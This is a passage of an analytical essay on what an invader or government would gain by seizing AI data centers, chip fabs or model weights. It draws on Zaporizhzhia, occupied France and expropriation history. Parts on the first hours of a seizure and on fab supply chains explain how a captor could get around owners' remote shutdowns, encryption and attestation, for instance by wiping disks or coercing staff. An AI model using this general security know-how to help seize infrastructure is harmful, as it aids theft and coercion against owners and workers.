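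The local grid eventually limits how much computing can be built in one place. A 5-gigawatt campus would use more electricity than London does on average. Many developers install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say this works best for hundreds of megawatts and becomes difficult for gigawatts. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) reports that Singapore stopped approving data centers in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. In 2022, Dublin's grid operator froze new projects except those that could generate their own power.

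Inference is much easier to spread out than training. Each request is a separate job that any group of chips with enough memory for the model can do without contact with other sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that the delay from using a distant data center hardly matters for most current uses, but it could matter for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Some countries also require companies to process certain data within their borders. If inference comes to use most of the world's compute, these pressures should make compute less concentrated by site and by country, even if the largest training campuses keep growing.

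### Chips and the machines that make them

Chip production is far more concentrated than data centers are. Van de Graaf writes that Nvidia designs most of the specialized chips for training advanced models and that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them almost exclusively in Taiwan. He gives no percentage, but a 90% share alone would add 0.81 to a Herfindahl index. South Korea and the United States also have advanced fabs but make few of the leading AI chips.

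Chip design is less concentrated than chip production. Google's own chips supply almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents, and Amazon designs chips too. But both companies, like Nvidia, depend on TSMC to make their chips, so their competition with Nvidia does little to reduce dependence on Taiwan.

The Chinese company Huawei is the main alternative, but its output is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

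Fabs depend on a monopoly for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. These machines use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, so the index for that market is exactly 1. Raw materials are another bottleneck. Van de Graaf puts China's share of silicon, gallium and rare earth refining at 80–90%, and China restricted gallium exports in 2023.

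Losing a chip supplier has a slower effect than losing a data center. If TSMC's fabs stopped tomorrow, every installed chip would keep working, whereas a car soon stops without new fuel. Companies would have to cancel expansions and keep chips beyond the usual three to six years. A year without new chips would still do severe damage to an industry whose largest sites double in capacity every seven months. Taiwan's fabs are therefore an obvious target for anyone who wants to hold AI back, whether or not an invader could run them.

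### Weights

A handful of companies, mostly American, own the weights of the most capable models and do not publish them. Other developers release open-weight models that anyone can download, so no one needs to capture those.

Copies of model weights are more widely spread than their ownership. A chip can't run a model without access to its weights, so every site that runs a model for users needs a copy, and a busy site needs many. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Amazon campuses in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania and of both SpaceXAI campuses in Memphis. It lists OpenAI at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave sites, including one in Norway. The large cloud companies also host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. A widely used model's weights are therefore almost certainly stored in many buildings, including some that belong to other companies. This evidence doesn't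 prove that a particular model's weights are at a particular site, because developers also use compute for research and training and don't publish where they keep their weights.

A Herfindahl index makes no sense for copies of model weights, because each copy contains the whole model. Storing copies at more sites protects the owner against loss but gives thieves more places to try. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a finger.

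### Who hosts the sites

Most of the large campuses are in rich countries with no recent civil war. Of the 99 in Epoch AI's database, 15 are in Texas, seven in Ohio and seven in Virginia. Those in Malaysia, Indonesia, Norway and China are generally much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026. Some of the American lead in these counts arises because Epoch AI has searched most thoroughly in the United States, although it tries to compensate by including smaller sites abroad.

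The Gulf could take a larger share. OpenAI and its partners plan a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover ten square miles. The world's five largest campuses today have a combined 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling, while the Abu Dhabi figure probably includes it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, partly because Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. But the region's electricity supply is limited. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

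The 22-month estimate predates the war in which Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Without the war, the Emirates rank first of the ten countries in the Carnegie model. If a long war delayed construction by a year, raised building costs by 20% and added a yearly insurance premium of 1% of the investment, they would fall to sixth, with returns about 7.8% below those in the United States. A cloud company that finds those returns too low can build in Texas instead.

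## Whether a seized data center keeps working

Colossus 2 in Memphis is full of expensive equipment, but its paying customers are elsewhere, and so is much of what the machines need to serve them. Unlike an oil company, a cloud company that loses a site can move its business to other sites, if they have room, and stop supporting the lost one.

How much output a captor keeps depends on how quickly he loses these complementary inputs and how many he can replace. In the best case for him, he seizes the campus undamaged, with the power on and the technicians still inside.

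### The first hours

Jobs that are already running continue when soldiers enter the building, but the owner can stop them as long as the campus still has a link to the outside. Most servers contain a separate controller that lets administrators switch the machine off, restart it or change its basic software from another city. The owner can also cancel the passwords and digital certificates that the machines use to identify themselves to each other. The captor can prevent this by cutting the link, but that would also disconnect the customers.

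A captor may be unable to restart the servers without the owner's help. Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored data, so a server needs a key, a long secret number, to read its own disks. Many operators keep these keys on separate machines, sometimes at another site. A server fetches its key when it starts and holds it in memory only while the power is on. A running server can therefore keep reading its disks after the building is seized, but if the power fails even briefly, it can't read them until someone supplies the key again.

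Disk encryption leaves data readable in memory while a chip is working on them. Newer processors and AI chips offer encryption in use, which keeps data encrypted whenever they are outside a protected area of the hardware. Even someone with full control of the server's operating system can't read them. The owner can combine this with hardware attestation, a way for a remote computer to check a machine before trusting it:

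1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software that is loading and signs it.
3. A key server elsewhere checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against a list of approved software.
4. If both match, the key server releases the keys that unlock the data.

The owner of a captured campus can remove all its machines from the approved list. But physical possession weakens attestation and the encryption of data in use, because they were designed mainly to stop software attacks.

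All these measures protect data and models, but they don't prevent a captor from erasing the disks, installing his own software and using the machines.

The captor would also have to replace the management software, which assigns jobs to chips, checks who may use them and records what to charge. Large operators run much of this software from elsewhere. Engineers usually design a site to survive a short loss of contact, so existing jobs may continue for a while, but many access credentials expire within hours or days. Free software can do most of the same work, but setting it up on tens of thousands of servers, in a network somebody else designed, would probably take a skilled team weeks or months.

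Meanwhile, the owner can redirect the data center's internet traffic. Users reach a service through numerical addresses that the owner announces to other networks. If the owner announces those addresses from another site, users' requests go there instead. The captor can buy a new connection from a friendly carrier, but the old customers' requests will still go to the owner's other site.

### The loss of customers

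Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the Colossus campuses, has had to disclose how much such customers pay. Its AI business took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly by renting computing capacity to developers such as Anthropic and Google (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Under a contract that SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The contract covers capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2 and lets either party leave on 90 days' notice, according to the filing quoted in Willison (2026).

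Anthropic has since agreed to rent more. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay up to $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and can't give notice until fixed periods end in early 2027.

A captor of the two campuses would not receive these payments. Anthropic owes the money to SpaceX, and Anthropic would have good reason to stop using the machines at once, since whoever held them might read its users' conversations or copy its models. Other customters might rent the computers if the price were low enough, but any large company that did so would risk lawsuits from the owner and sanctions from the owner's government.

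Staffing is a smaller problem at first. A large campus commonly employs several dozen to a few hundred permanent technicians, electricians, mechanics and guards, few enough for a captor to replace or detain. But many of the engineers who maintain its software work elsewhere, and equipment makers send their own specialists to fix serious faults.

### Months without spare parts

AI chips fail often enough that large operators treat failure as routine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, 419 unexpected faults interrupted the training over 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

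A common estimate is that 9% of AI chips fail each year, a figure SpaceDaily cites from a Meta study of Llama. The 220 interruptions in the Llama 3 log caused by faulty chips and their memory give about the same rate when scaled up to a year. But some chips that cause an interruption work again after a restart, so 9% is probably too high as a rate of permanent loss.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips. If each server has eight chips, the rate in the Llama 3 log was about 3.9, so the rate fell by about 40%.

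Larger training jobs are even harder to keep running, because in the usual method every chip has to wait when one fails. With 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups, so that a fault stops only one group. A captor without such software could use the chips for smaller jobs. Inference would be easier to keep running than training, because a failed server interrupts only the requests it was handling.

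A seized data center would gradually lose machines if nobody repaired them. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2–5% of hardware fails each month and that many of the faults need repair by the vendor. If a captor could repair nothing, between 54% and 78% of the machines would be left after a year. In practice, the captor could fix some faults and strip broken servers for parts.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates from two and a half years of errors on a system called Delta that an operator needs 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures. A captor who had lost most of his customers would have far more idle capacity than that. If his chips failed at Meta's rate of 9% a year and he got no new ones, 69% would still work after four years.

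A captor would have fewer substitutes for large transformers, cooling pumps and main network switches than for chips, because a campus has far fewer of them. The failure of one can stop a whole hall. New large transformers often take more than a year to arrive, even for buyers not under sanctions.

### How long the chips are worth running

The longest public record of chips under heavy use comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 graphics chips that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on this record for its average of 2.8 years before failure. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reaches a much longer estimate by looking only at the best-cooled section of the machine, where over 95% of the chips survived three years and from about 60% to over 90% survived six, depending on their position.

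Early defects explain part of the difference, since the replacements Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted longer. Cooling probably explains some of the rest, and a captor short of parts and mechanics may not cool the chips well.

A chip that still works perfectly can also stop earning enough to pay for its electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that this would happen quickly. Rents for Nvidia's H100 chip had dropped from over $8 an hour to about $2, and newer chips did much more work with the same electricity.

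Rents for older AI chips rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, showing H100 rents up 35% since January. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that customers had booked all the capacity due to open by August or September. A shortage like this raises what a captor could earn from old chips and leaves the owner with fewer places to move its customers.

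Chips can get faster with age because programmers find better ways to use them. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) say software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. A captor cut off from the manufacturer would miss some of these gains but could still download whatever other programmers publish.

A captured campus would lose its value for training leading models sooner than its value for lighter work. Experts who spoke to CNN for *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought chips were useful for training large models for 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several years more. The campus could also fall behind as competing sites grew. If the largest campuses kept doubling their capacity every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates they have recently, a campus that ranked first when captured would have less than a hundredth of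 the leader's capacity four years later.

### What a captured campus could earn

The formula for expected gain can turn these rates of decline into money. Suppose a campus earned $10 billion a year and its captor, with a discount rate of 10%, holds it for four years. In a slow decline, he keeps most of the customers or finds others who pay as much, and output drops to 90, 80, 70 and 60% of its earlier level in successive years. That is a little faster than a 9% yearly loss of chips would imply. In a fast decline, most customers leave at once, and output is 20, 10, 5 and 2.5%. In billions of dollars:

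slow decline: 9/1.1 + 8/1.1² + 7/1.1³ + 6/1.1⁴ ≈ 24

fast decline: 2/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 0.5/1.1³ + 0.25/1.1⁴ ≈ 3

Anthropic's original contract, at $15 billion a year, allows a more realistic calculation, though it covers capacity at two sites.

| Year | Retained output, slow decline | Discounted income ($bn) | Retained output, fast decline | Discounted income ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12.3 | 20% | 2.7 |
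| 2 | 80% | 9.9 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 70% | 7.9 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 6.1 | 2.5% | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **36.2** | | **4.8** |

At $3.1 billion a month, the totals would be about $90 billion and $12 billion. All these figures still have to be multiplied by p, the chance of success, and then reduced by C, the cost of the attempt.

The contract price isn't unusual for SpaceX. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* gives the company's computing capacity as 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. Its AI business was therefore earning about $18 billion a year per gigawatt, including some income from software.

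SpaceX needs much of that money to recover what it spent on construction. A captor has no such cost to recover, so nearly everything above his running costs is gain until the equipment wears out. But he still has to pay those running costs, which haven't been subtracted from the contract price. Electricity for a one-gigawatt campus costs about half a billion dollars a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Suppose power, staff and repairs together cost $1.5 billion a year, even as output falls. Over four years this takes about $4.8 billion off each total, leaving $31 billion in the slow decline and nothing in the fast one.

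In the fast decline, the captor would gain about $1.4 billion in the first year, break even in the second and lose money from the third, so he would do best to close the campus after one year. He could gain more by switching off idle machines, but his gain would still be a small fraction of the campus's $47 billion cost.

No one is known to have captured a large AI campus and sold its output, so the 20% at the start of the fast decline is a guess. That guess matters more than any of the failure rates, because the chips would age at about the same speed in both cases and nearly all the difference between $36 billion and $5 billion comes from whether anyone keeps paying.

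### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine gives some idea of how a large, complicated site fares under a captor with its own experts. Russian troops took the plant, Europe's largest and previously the source of about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity, on March 3–4, 2022. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, builds reactors of the same general type, and many of the Ukrainian staff kept working under occupation. A captor of a data center might lack such expertise and staff.

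The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant kept producing electricity for about six months after its seizure. Staff shut down the last working reactor on September 11, 2022, after damage from military strikes had forced it to run at critically low power for three days, according to EFE's *Last reactor at Ukraine’s Zaporizhzhia switched off*. The plant has a capacity of 6,000 megawatts but has generated no electricity since, according to UA.News' *External power supply has been restored at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2026).

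The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant still consumes electricity, because reactor fuel needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down. The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026) reports that all six reactors are in cold shutdown and that only one of the plant's ten prewar outside power lines is left. That line failed on November 25, 2026. Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026) describes the plant's 28th switch to diesel generators since the war began. Its managers had a little more than ten days' supply of diesel and turned off the heating in freezing weather to save it.

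The Zaporizhzhia plant may also be short of staff. Ukrainian military intelligence claims that only 1,450 employees are on site, compared with about 11,000 before the war, according to UA.News' *All six power units at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. Ukraine is a party to the war, so the number needs some caution.

In the formula, retained output has been zero for more than four years while running costs have continued. Russia deprived Ukraine of the electricity but has earned nothing from selling it. Russia's nuclear engineers could not make up for the loss of safe, reliable power lines in a war zone. A data center would be easier to keep going, since a server that loses power stops, whereas a reactor without cooling may melt. A campus far from the fighting might also have no trouble getting electricity. But a captured campus needs customers willing to trust it with their data, whereas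 Russia could have sold the plant's output to any household on a connected grid.

### The stolen farm machines

Also in southern Ukraine, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a dealership in occupied Melitopol, CNN reported in 2022. They hauled some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When they tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN attributed this to a single unnamed contact. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also said remote locks had stopped the stolen machines from working.

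The lock may only have delayed the thieves. CNN's contact said they had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and that even the spare parts would bring in some money. DW notes that some experts thought hackers could unlock the machines. Some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of software from John Deere, one of the manufacturers, to get around its repair restrictions. Troops were also hauling grain, which no manufacturer can lock, from silos around Melitopol to Crimea.

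AI chips generally don't have a lock like the one on the harvesters. A data center's owner can disable its servers, but someone who seizes them can probably use the chips again by replacing the servers' software. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and argued that adding one would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

Some researchers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless their digital licenses are renewed periodically. Even an undamaged data center would then lose some or all of its computing power after the licenses expired, unless its captor could bypass the requirement. The licenses would also give the manufacturer or its government power over every lawful buyer, and many buyers would object.

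### Ways to keep more of it running

A captor can force people to work, as gunmen in Sudan did when they held data center engineers. Force works best when he can check the result. He can see whether a technician has replaced a pump, but he may not be able to tell whether an engineer has misconfigured the network on purpose. Threatening the local staff also cannot get him keys they never had or bring back customers.

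A state with a technology industry needs fewer captive workers. Chinese companies, for example, run large AI clusters with their own engineers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites failure data from Alibaba, which found that problems with a single switch or its links would crash a large training job once or twice a month. Alibaba connected each server to two switches so that it would stay online if one failed. People who can design such a network could probably learn to run a captured one, given time and the original plans.

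Such a state could also replace the owner's models with an open-weight model, which runs on captured chips without a key from its developer. The income would be modest, because every other cloud company can offer the same model, usually on legally acquired computers. But a government may want the compute for its own research, surveillance or weapons design. R(t) is then the value of the computing to that government, which may be well above the market price if export controls prevent it from buying chips.

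Epoch AI's figures suggest that Colossus 2 alone now has roughly one and a half times the computing capacity that all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A state short of chips could therefore add noticeably to its compute by seizing a large campus, though a realistic target would be in a weaker country than the United States. This is the most plausible route to the slow decline, because a government that uses the machines itself doesn't need to keep any customers.

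Automation could further reduce the need for staff. Software handled all but three of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 log without significant help from people. Meta's engineers later deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test a diagnostic tool, and Salpekar and colleagues report that it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes C4, another system already in use, which detects faulty components and starts recovery by itself. AI systems may take over more of this work.

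These systems mostly recover by moving a job to healthy machines, and somebody still has to replace the broken ones. Some faults are also hard to diagnose automatically. In the later Meta job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers, and some investigations took several days.

Automation helps a captor only if he controls it. If the owner runs the campus through software or an AI model at another site, the owner can cut off access at once, and the captor may find fewer local technicians who can do the work by hand. If everything runs on the captured machines, including an open-weight model running maintenance, the automation could replace many of the staff who fled.

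## What an invader would gain from a captured chip factory

The captor of a chip factory could use the finished chips himself or sell them to customers, who would not have to trust him with their data as a data center's customers would. But a fab needs more from outside than a data center does, and needs it constantly. The obvious test case is Taiwan, whose fabs make nearly all the leading AI chips. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. It would also be an unusually capable captor, because it has its own chip designers, fabs and experienced engineers.

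### What a fab needs each week

A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge fab and goes through roughly a thousand steps. Machines add a thin layer of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unwanted material and repeat the process. If 99.99% of chips survive each of 1,000 steps, 90% work at the end. If the rate falls to 99.9% per step, only 37% work, and at 99.5% fewer than 1% do. Real steps are not equally risky, but an invader could run each of them nearly as well as TSMC and still produce few working chips to sell.

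Keeping the error rate that low takes constant supplies and attention:

- **Lithography service and parts.** ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines make their light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, which gradually dirties the mirrors. The machines need regular servicing, updates and new parts.
- **Chemicals.** Japanese companies make most EUV photoresist, and it spoils within months, so a fab can't stockpile years of it.
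- **Designs.** A captor could keep printing the designs already on site but would get no new ones from Nvidia, Apple and TSMC's other customers.
- **Process engineers.** They watch the measurements from each step and keep adjusting the machines.
- **Power.** Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy, mostly by sea.
- **Customers and memory.** An AI processor is of little use without fast memory chips, most of which come from South Korea.

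### Whether the machines can be switched off from abroad

ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the EUV machines if China invades Taiwan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2024) that relies almost entirely on unnamed sources. The sources said that ASML could shut the machines down remotely and had assured the Dutch government of this, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. TNW (2024), which also got no comment from ASML, speculated that the machines' millions of lines of code might include a kill switch.

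Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, gave the best on-the-record evidence when he told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. That could be true even without a kill switch because, according to Bloomberg's sources, EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

An invader might block a shut-off command by cutting the fab's outside connections first, but would also lose ASML's remote help. TSMC's staff could keep the machines running for a while, since ASML lets some customers do part of the routine maintenance themselves. The trade publication Evertiq doubts that the specialists would stay in Taiwan during an invasion.

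The reported shut-off covers only EUV machines. Older lithography machines print coarser patterns and are easier to keep running without their maker's help. Dutch ministers Klever and Veldkamp (2024) answered questions in parliament about a news report that Russia was making chips for weapons with old ASML machines. Chinese fabs have used older machines to make fairly advanced chips, but slowly and with many defective chips. The Dutch government has since moved to control exports of services and certain spare parts for less advanced equipment too.

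An invader could take apart captured EUV machines, even broken ones, to learn how to build its own, though that would take years and produce no chips in the meantime. TSMC has bought more of these machines than any other company, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell them to China. China would gain less from capturing them if it already had the technology. In 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, faced questions about a Bloomberg report that American officials suspected China might have it.

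### How Germany made France pay

Scholars have long disputed whether conquest is profitable, which bears on how much a captured fab would yield. By the 1990s, many thought that conquering a modern country no longer was, because a nationalistic population would strike, sabotage and work slowly. But Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied occupations of industrial societies from the First World War to the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe and concluded that ruthless invaders could profit from them.

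Occupied France is the strongest case. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts French payments to Germany at 19.5% of national income in 1940, about 37% in each of the next two years and 55.5% in 1943. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because official income figures missed a large black market. The paper also cites the historian Alan Milward's estimate that the occupied countries together gave Germany revenue equal to 40% of its own tax revenue, and that 42% of this came from France. France alone therefore gave Germany the equivalent of about 17% of its own tax revenue.

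Germany got this money without having to run French factories. It left a French government in place at Vichy, charged it 400 million francs a day for the "costs" of the occupation and let it decide how to pay. Vichy raised the funds through taxes, bonds and new money, and France's central bank credited them to a German account. Germany used the account to buy French goods at an exchange rate that made them cheap. Vichy cooperated partly because it feared the Germans would otherwise take the goods by force. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* quotes the economists' conclusion that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact."

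Overall, Liberman estimated that an unwilling vassal is economically worth about half as much as a committed ally. He found that conquest paid poorly in Belgium during the First World War and at first in the Ruhr, which France and Belgium occupied in 1923, and he blamed the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. Alex Danchev objected in a Times Higher Education review, *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), that Liberman's figures leave out how other countries respond. Germany, for example, collected a great deal from France and then lost the war. Liberman acknowledged that he measured s(t)R(t) in the formula for expected gain and set C aside.

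### Why advanced industry might yield less

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted that coercion can suppress resistance but doubted that Liberman's cases were representative. Countries that are easy to conquer may also be easy to exploit, so a study of successful occupations will tend to miss the populations that would have resisted most. Brooks also thought the Soviet case, the only one after 1945, counted against Liberman. A 1988 report put Soviet subsidies to Eastern European allies at $17 billion a year.

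Brooks mainly argued that advanced economies had changed so much that conquering them would yield little, even if nobody resisted. A supervisor can see whether a laborer is digging, but can't tell by watching whether an engineer at a screen is working. Machines lose much of their value without the people trained to run them. Investors avoid places where a new ruler might confiscate their money, and the loss of investment matters most in industries that have to keep innovating.

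Companies had also spread production across many countries. Brooks wrote that an invader could once capture nearly everything needed to build a car, but now might get only a transmission factory. The invader could still sell transmissions, perhaps at a high price if buyers had no other source. But they would look for another supplier, because the factory might be bombed, sanctioned or cut off from its transport routes.

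Brooks admitted that he had too few cases for a strong test, because no army had conquered a highly advanced economy since the changes he described.

### Which account fits a fab

Many of TSMC's employees in Taiwan would probably go back to work after an invasion, as Liberman's evidence suggests. Most could not leave quickly if the invader closed the borders, and they would need wages. However, any deliberate mistakes would be as hard to spot as in a captured data center.

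Vichy could deliver French goods because it governed the people who made them. A compliant government in Taipei could order TSMC to cooperate, but it could not make foreign suppliers do the same, such as ASML, which sends parts from the Netherlands, or the Japanese companies that supply photoresist. Liberman's own work on Western Europe supports Brooks here. He attributed the fall in output under German occupation to a shortage of raw materials such as coal and metals, not to resistance, and a shortage of photoresist could similarly stop a fab.

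TSMC earned about 69% of its wafer revenue in 2024 from its more advanced chips and 31% from older types. If an invader lost all the advanced production and kept half the rest, it would retain roughly 15% of that revenue. The remaining chips would also be the ones China needed least, since it already makes large numbers of older types.

Brooks's argument is weaker on customers, because he assumed they could usually find another supplier, and nobody could replace TSMC within a year or two. An invader who held the fabs might offer to keep selling chips if foreign governments let the parts and chemicals through. Each side would have something the other needed, much as Siaka Stevens and the diamond dealers did in Sierra Leone. Such a deal is the most likely way for a captured fab to keep producing advanced chips. But the Netherlands would have to service machines for an invader when it won't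 even sell them to China in peacetime. The invader's bargaining power would also shrink as the machines broke down.

Brooks also expected rich countries to lose interest in conquest because their companies could buy what they wanted abroad. Export controls and Taiwan's limits on Chinese investment prevent Chinese companies from doing much of this. These restrictions give China a reason to want the fabs, one that Brooks's theory doesn't cover, but they don't make the fabs any easier to run.

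### The silicon shield and the broken nest

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, in which he argued that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. By this argument, China would hurt its own economy by stopping production because it buys many Taiwanese chips, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island because it depends on the chips too. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the term in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*.

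Jared McKinney and Peter Harris worried that the factories might instead make Taiwan more tempting. In "Broken Nest," a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, they proposed that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. They suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed, along with plans to evacuate skilled workers. They hoped the threat could deter China without committing the United States to a war between great powers.

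Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's factories to keep them from an invader. Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that there was no need to blow up TSMC, because it could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment such as ASML's. In 2023, after an American congressman raised the idea of destroying the factories, defense minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate it.

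Chen's reply is persuasive if the suppliers would cut off an invader, since explosives would then add little. The threat to destroy the fabs is also hard to believe, because once China had landed, carrying it out would ruin what remained of Taiwan's economy and deprive the United States of chips it might still hope to recover. An automatic mechanism would remove that doubt, but a false alarm could then destroy the industry in peacetime. China's claim to Taiwan is also older than TSMC, so losing some factories may not deter leaders willing to fight a major war over it.

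### Taking the fabs or denying them to a rival

China might gain from the loss of the fabs if the United States lost more, although both the silicon shield and the broken nest assume that China would regret it. Suppose the United States would lose 100 units from a shutdown and China 60, and Chinese leaders value each unit of American loss at half a unit. They would count the shutdown as 50 − 60, a net loss of 10. If export controls had already cut China off from many of the chips, it would have fewer to lose, and its own loss might be only 30. The shutdown would then be a net gain of 20, before subtracting China's losses from an attack. These numbers are invented to illustrate how export controls can weaken the shield.

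This motive would also make the "broken nest" strategy of threatening to blow up the fabs counterproductive. The threat may deter an invader who wants to run them, but if he mainly wants the United States not to have them, destroying them would achieve his aim.

An attacker could deny chips to a rival without invading. Missiles could wreck the fabs, or a blockade could cut off their fuel and chemicals, and either would require much less than landing an army and governing Taiwan's 23 million people. The wish to deny chips to a rival therefore explains a strike or a blockade better than it explains a conquest. Denial would also work slowly, because chips already installed would keep running.

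New fabs elsewhere reduce what an invader could achieve by attacking Taiwan's fabs. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips would eventually be in Arizona. If the United States can make more chips at home, it would lose less in an attack on Taiwan's fabs, but it would also have less reason to defend them.

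## Why governments expropriate oil more often than technology

A government can capture a factory or data center on its own soil without an army. It can pass a law, send police and appoint new managers, while the local staff and power supply stay in place. Governments in developing countries have taken foreign companies' property hundreds of times since 1960, and oil fields and mines make up a much larger share of these cases than of the economy.

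### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon offered the best-known explanation in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Before a mining company invests, it can choose another country, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't take its money back. Suppose it spent $1 billion and now earns $200 million a year above its running costs. If the government raises its taxes by $190 million a year, the company would need 100 years to earn back $1 billion, but it would still rather keep the mine open for $10 million a year than abandon it.

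Vernon called the original deal an obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) describe the company's assets as turning into hostages, which lets the government demand anything from higher taxes to the whole business. The model explained the seizures of mines and oil fields in the 1970s well, but they note that it explained manufacturing much less well. A likely reason is that a manufacturer regains bargaining power whenever it brings a new product or process that the host country can't get elsewhere.

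*Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp 2012) models a company that no court protects, so its only safeguard is that it runs the business better than the government could. The size of this advantage predicts which industries a government will take first. An earlier version of the paper finds that investment lasts only if the government is bad enough at running the business. But a government that is extremely bad at it can't credibly threaten to take over, so it gets only a small share of the income.

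Foreign investors once also had their own country's soldiers to protect them. Frieden (1994), in *International investment and colonial control*, argued that colonial rule was most likely where foreigners owned assets whose rents were easy to seize or protect, and where one power could protect those assets without help from others. Soldiers can hold a mine or a plantation, but they can do much less for a factory that depends on technology and customers abroad.

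After the colonial powers withdrew, expropriation became realistic. FREE Policy Briefs reports that oil and gas companies responded by backloading their contracts, postponing the government's benefits so that it always had something to lose by breaking the deal.

### What governments took

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin started the standard count of expropriations. He counted one "act" whenever a government forced out the foreign owners of any number of firms in one industry in one year. Other researchers extended his list, and *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) tabulates the results by sector. The total is 625 acts, with 136 in the 1960s, 423 in the 1970s and only 66 from 1980 to 2006.

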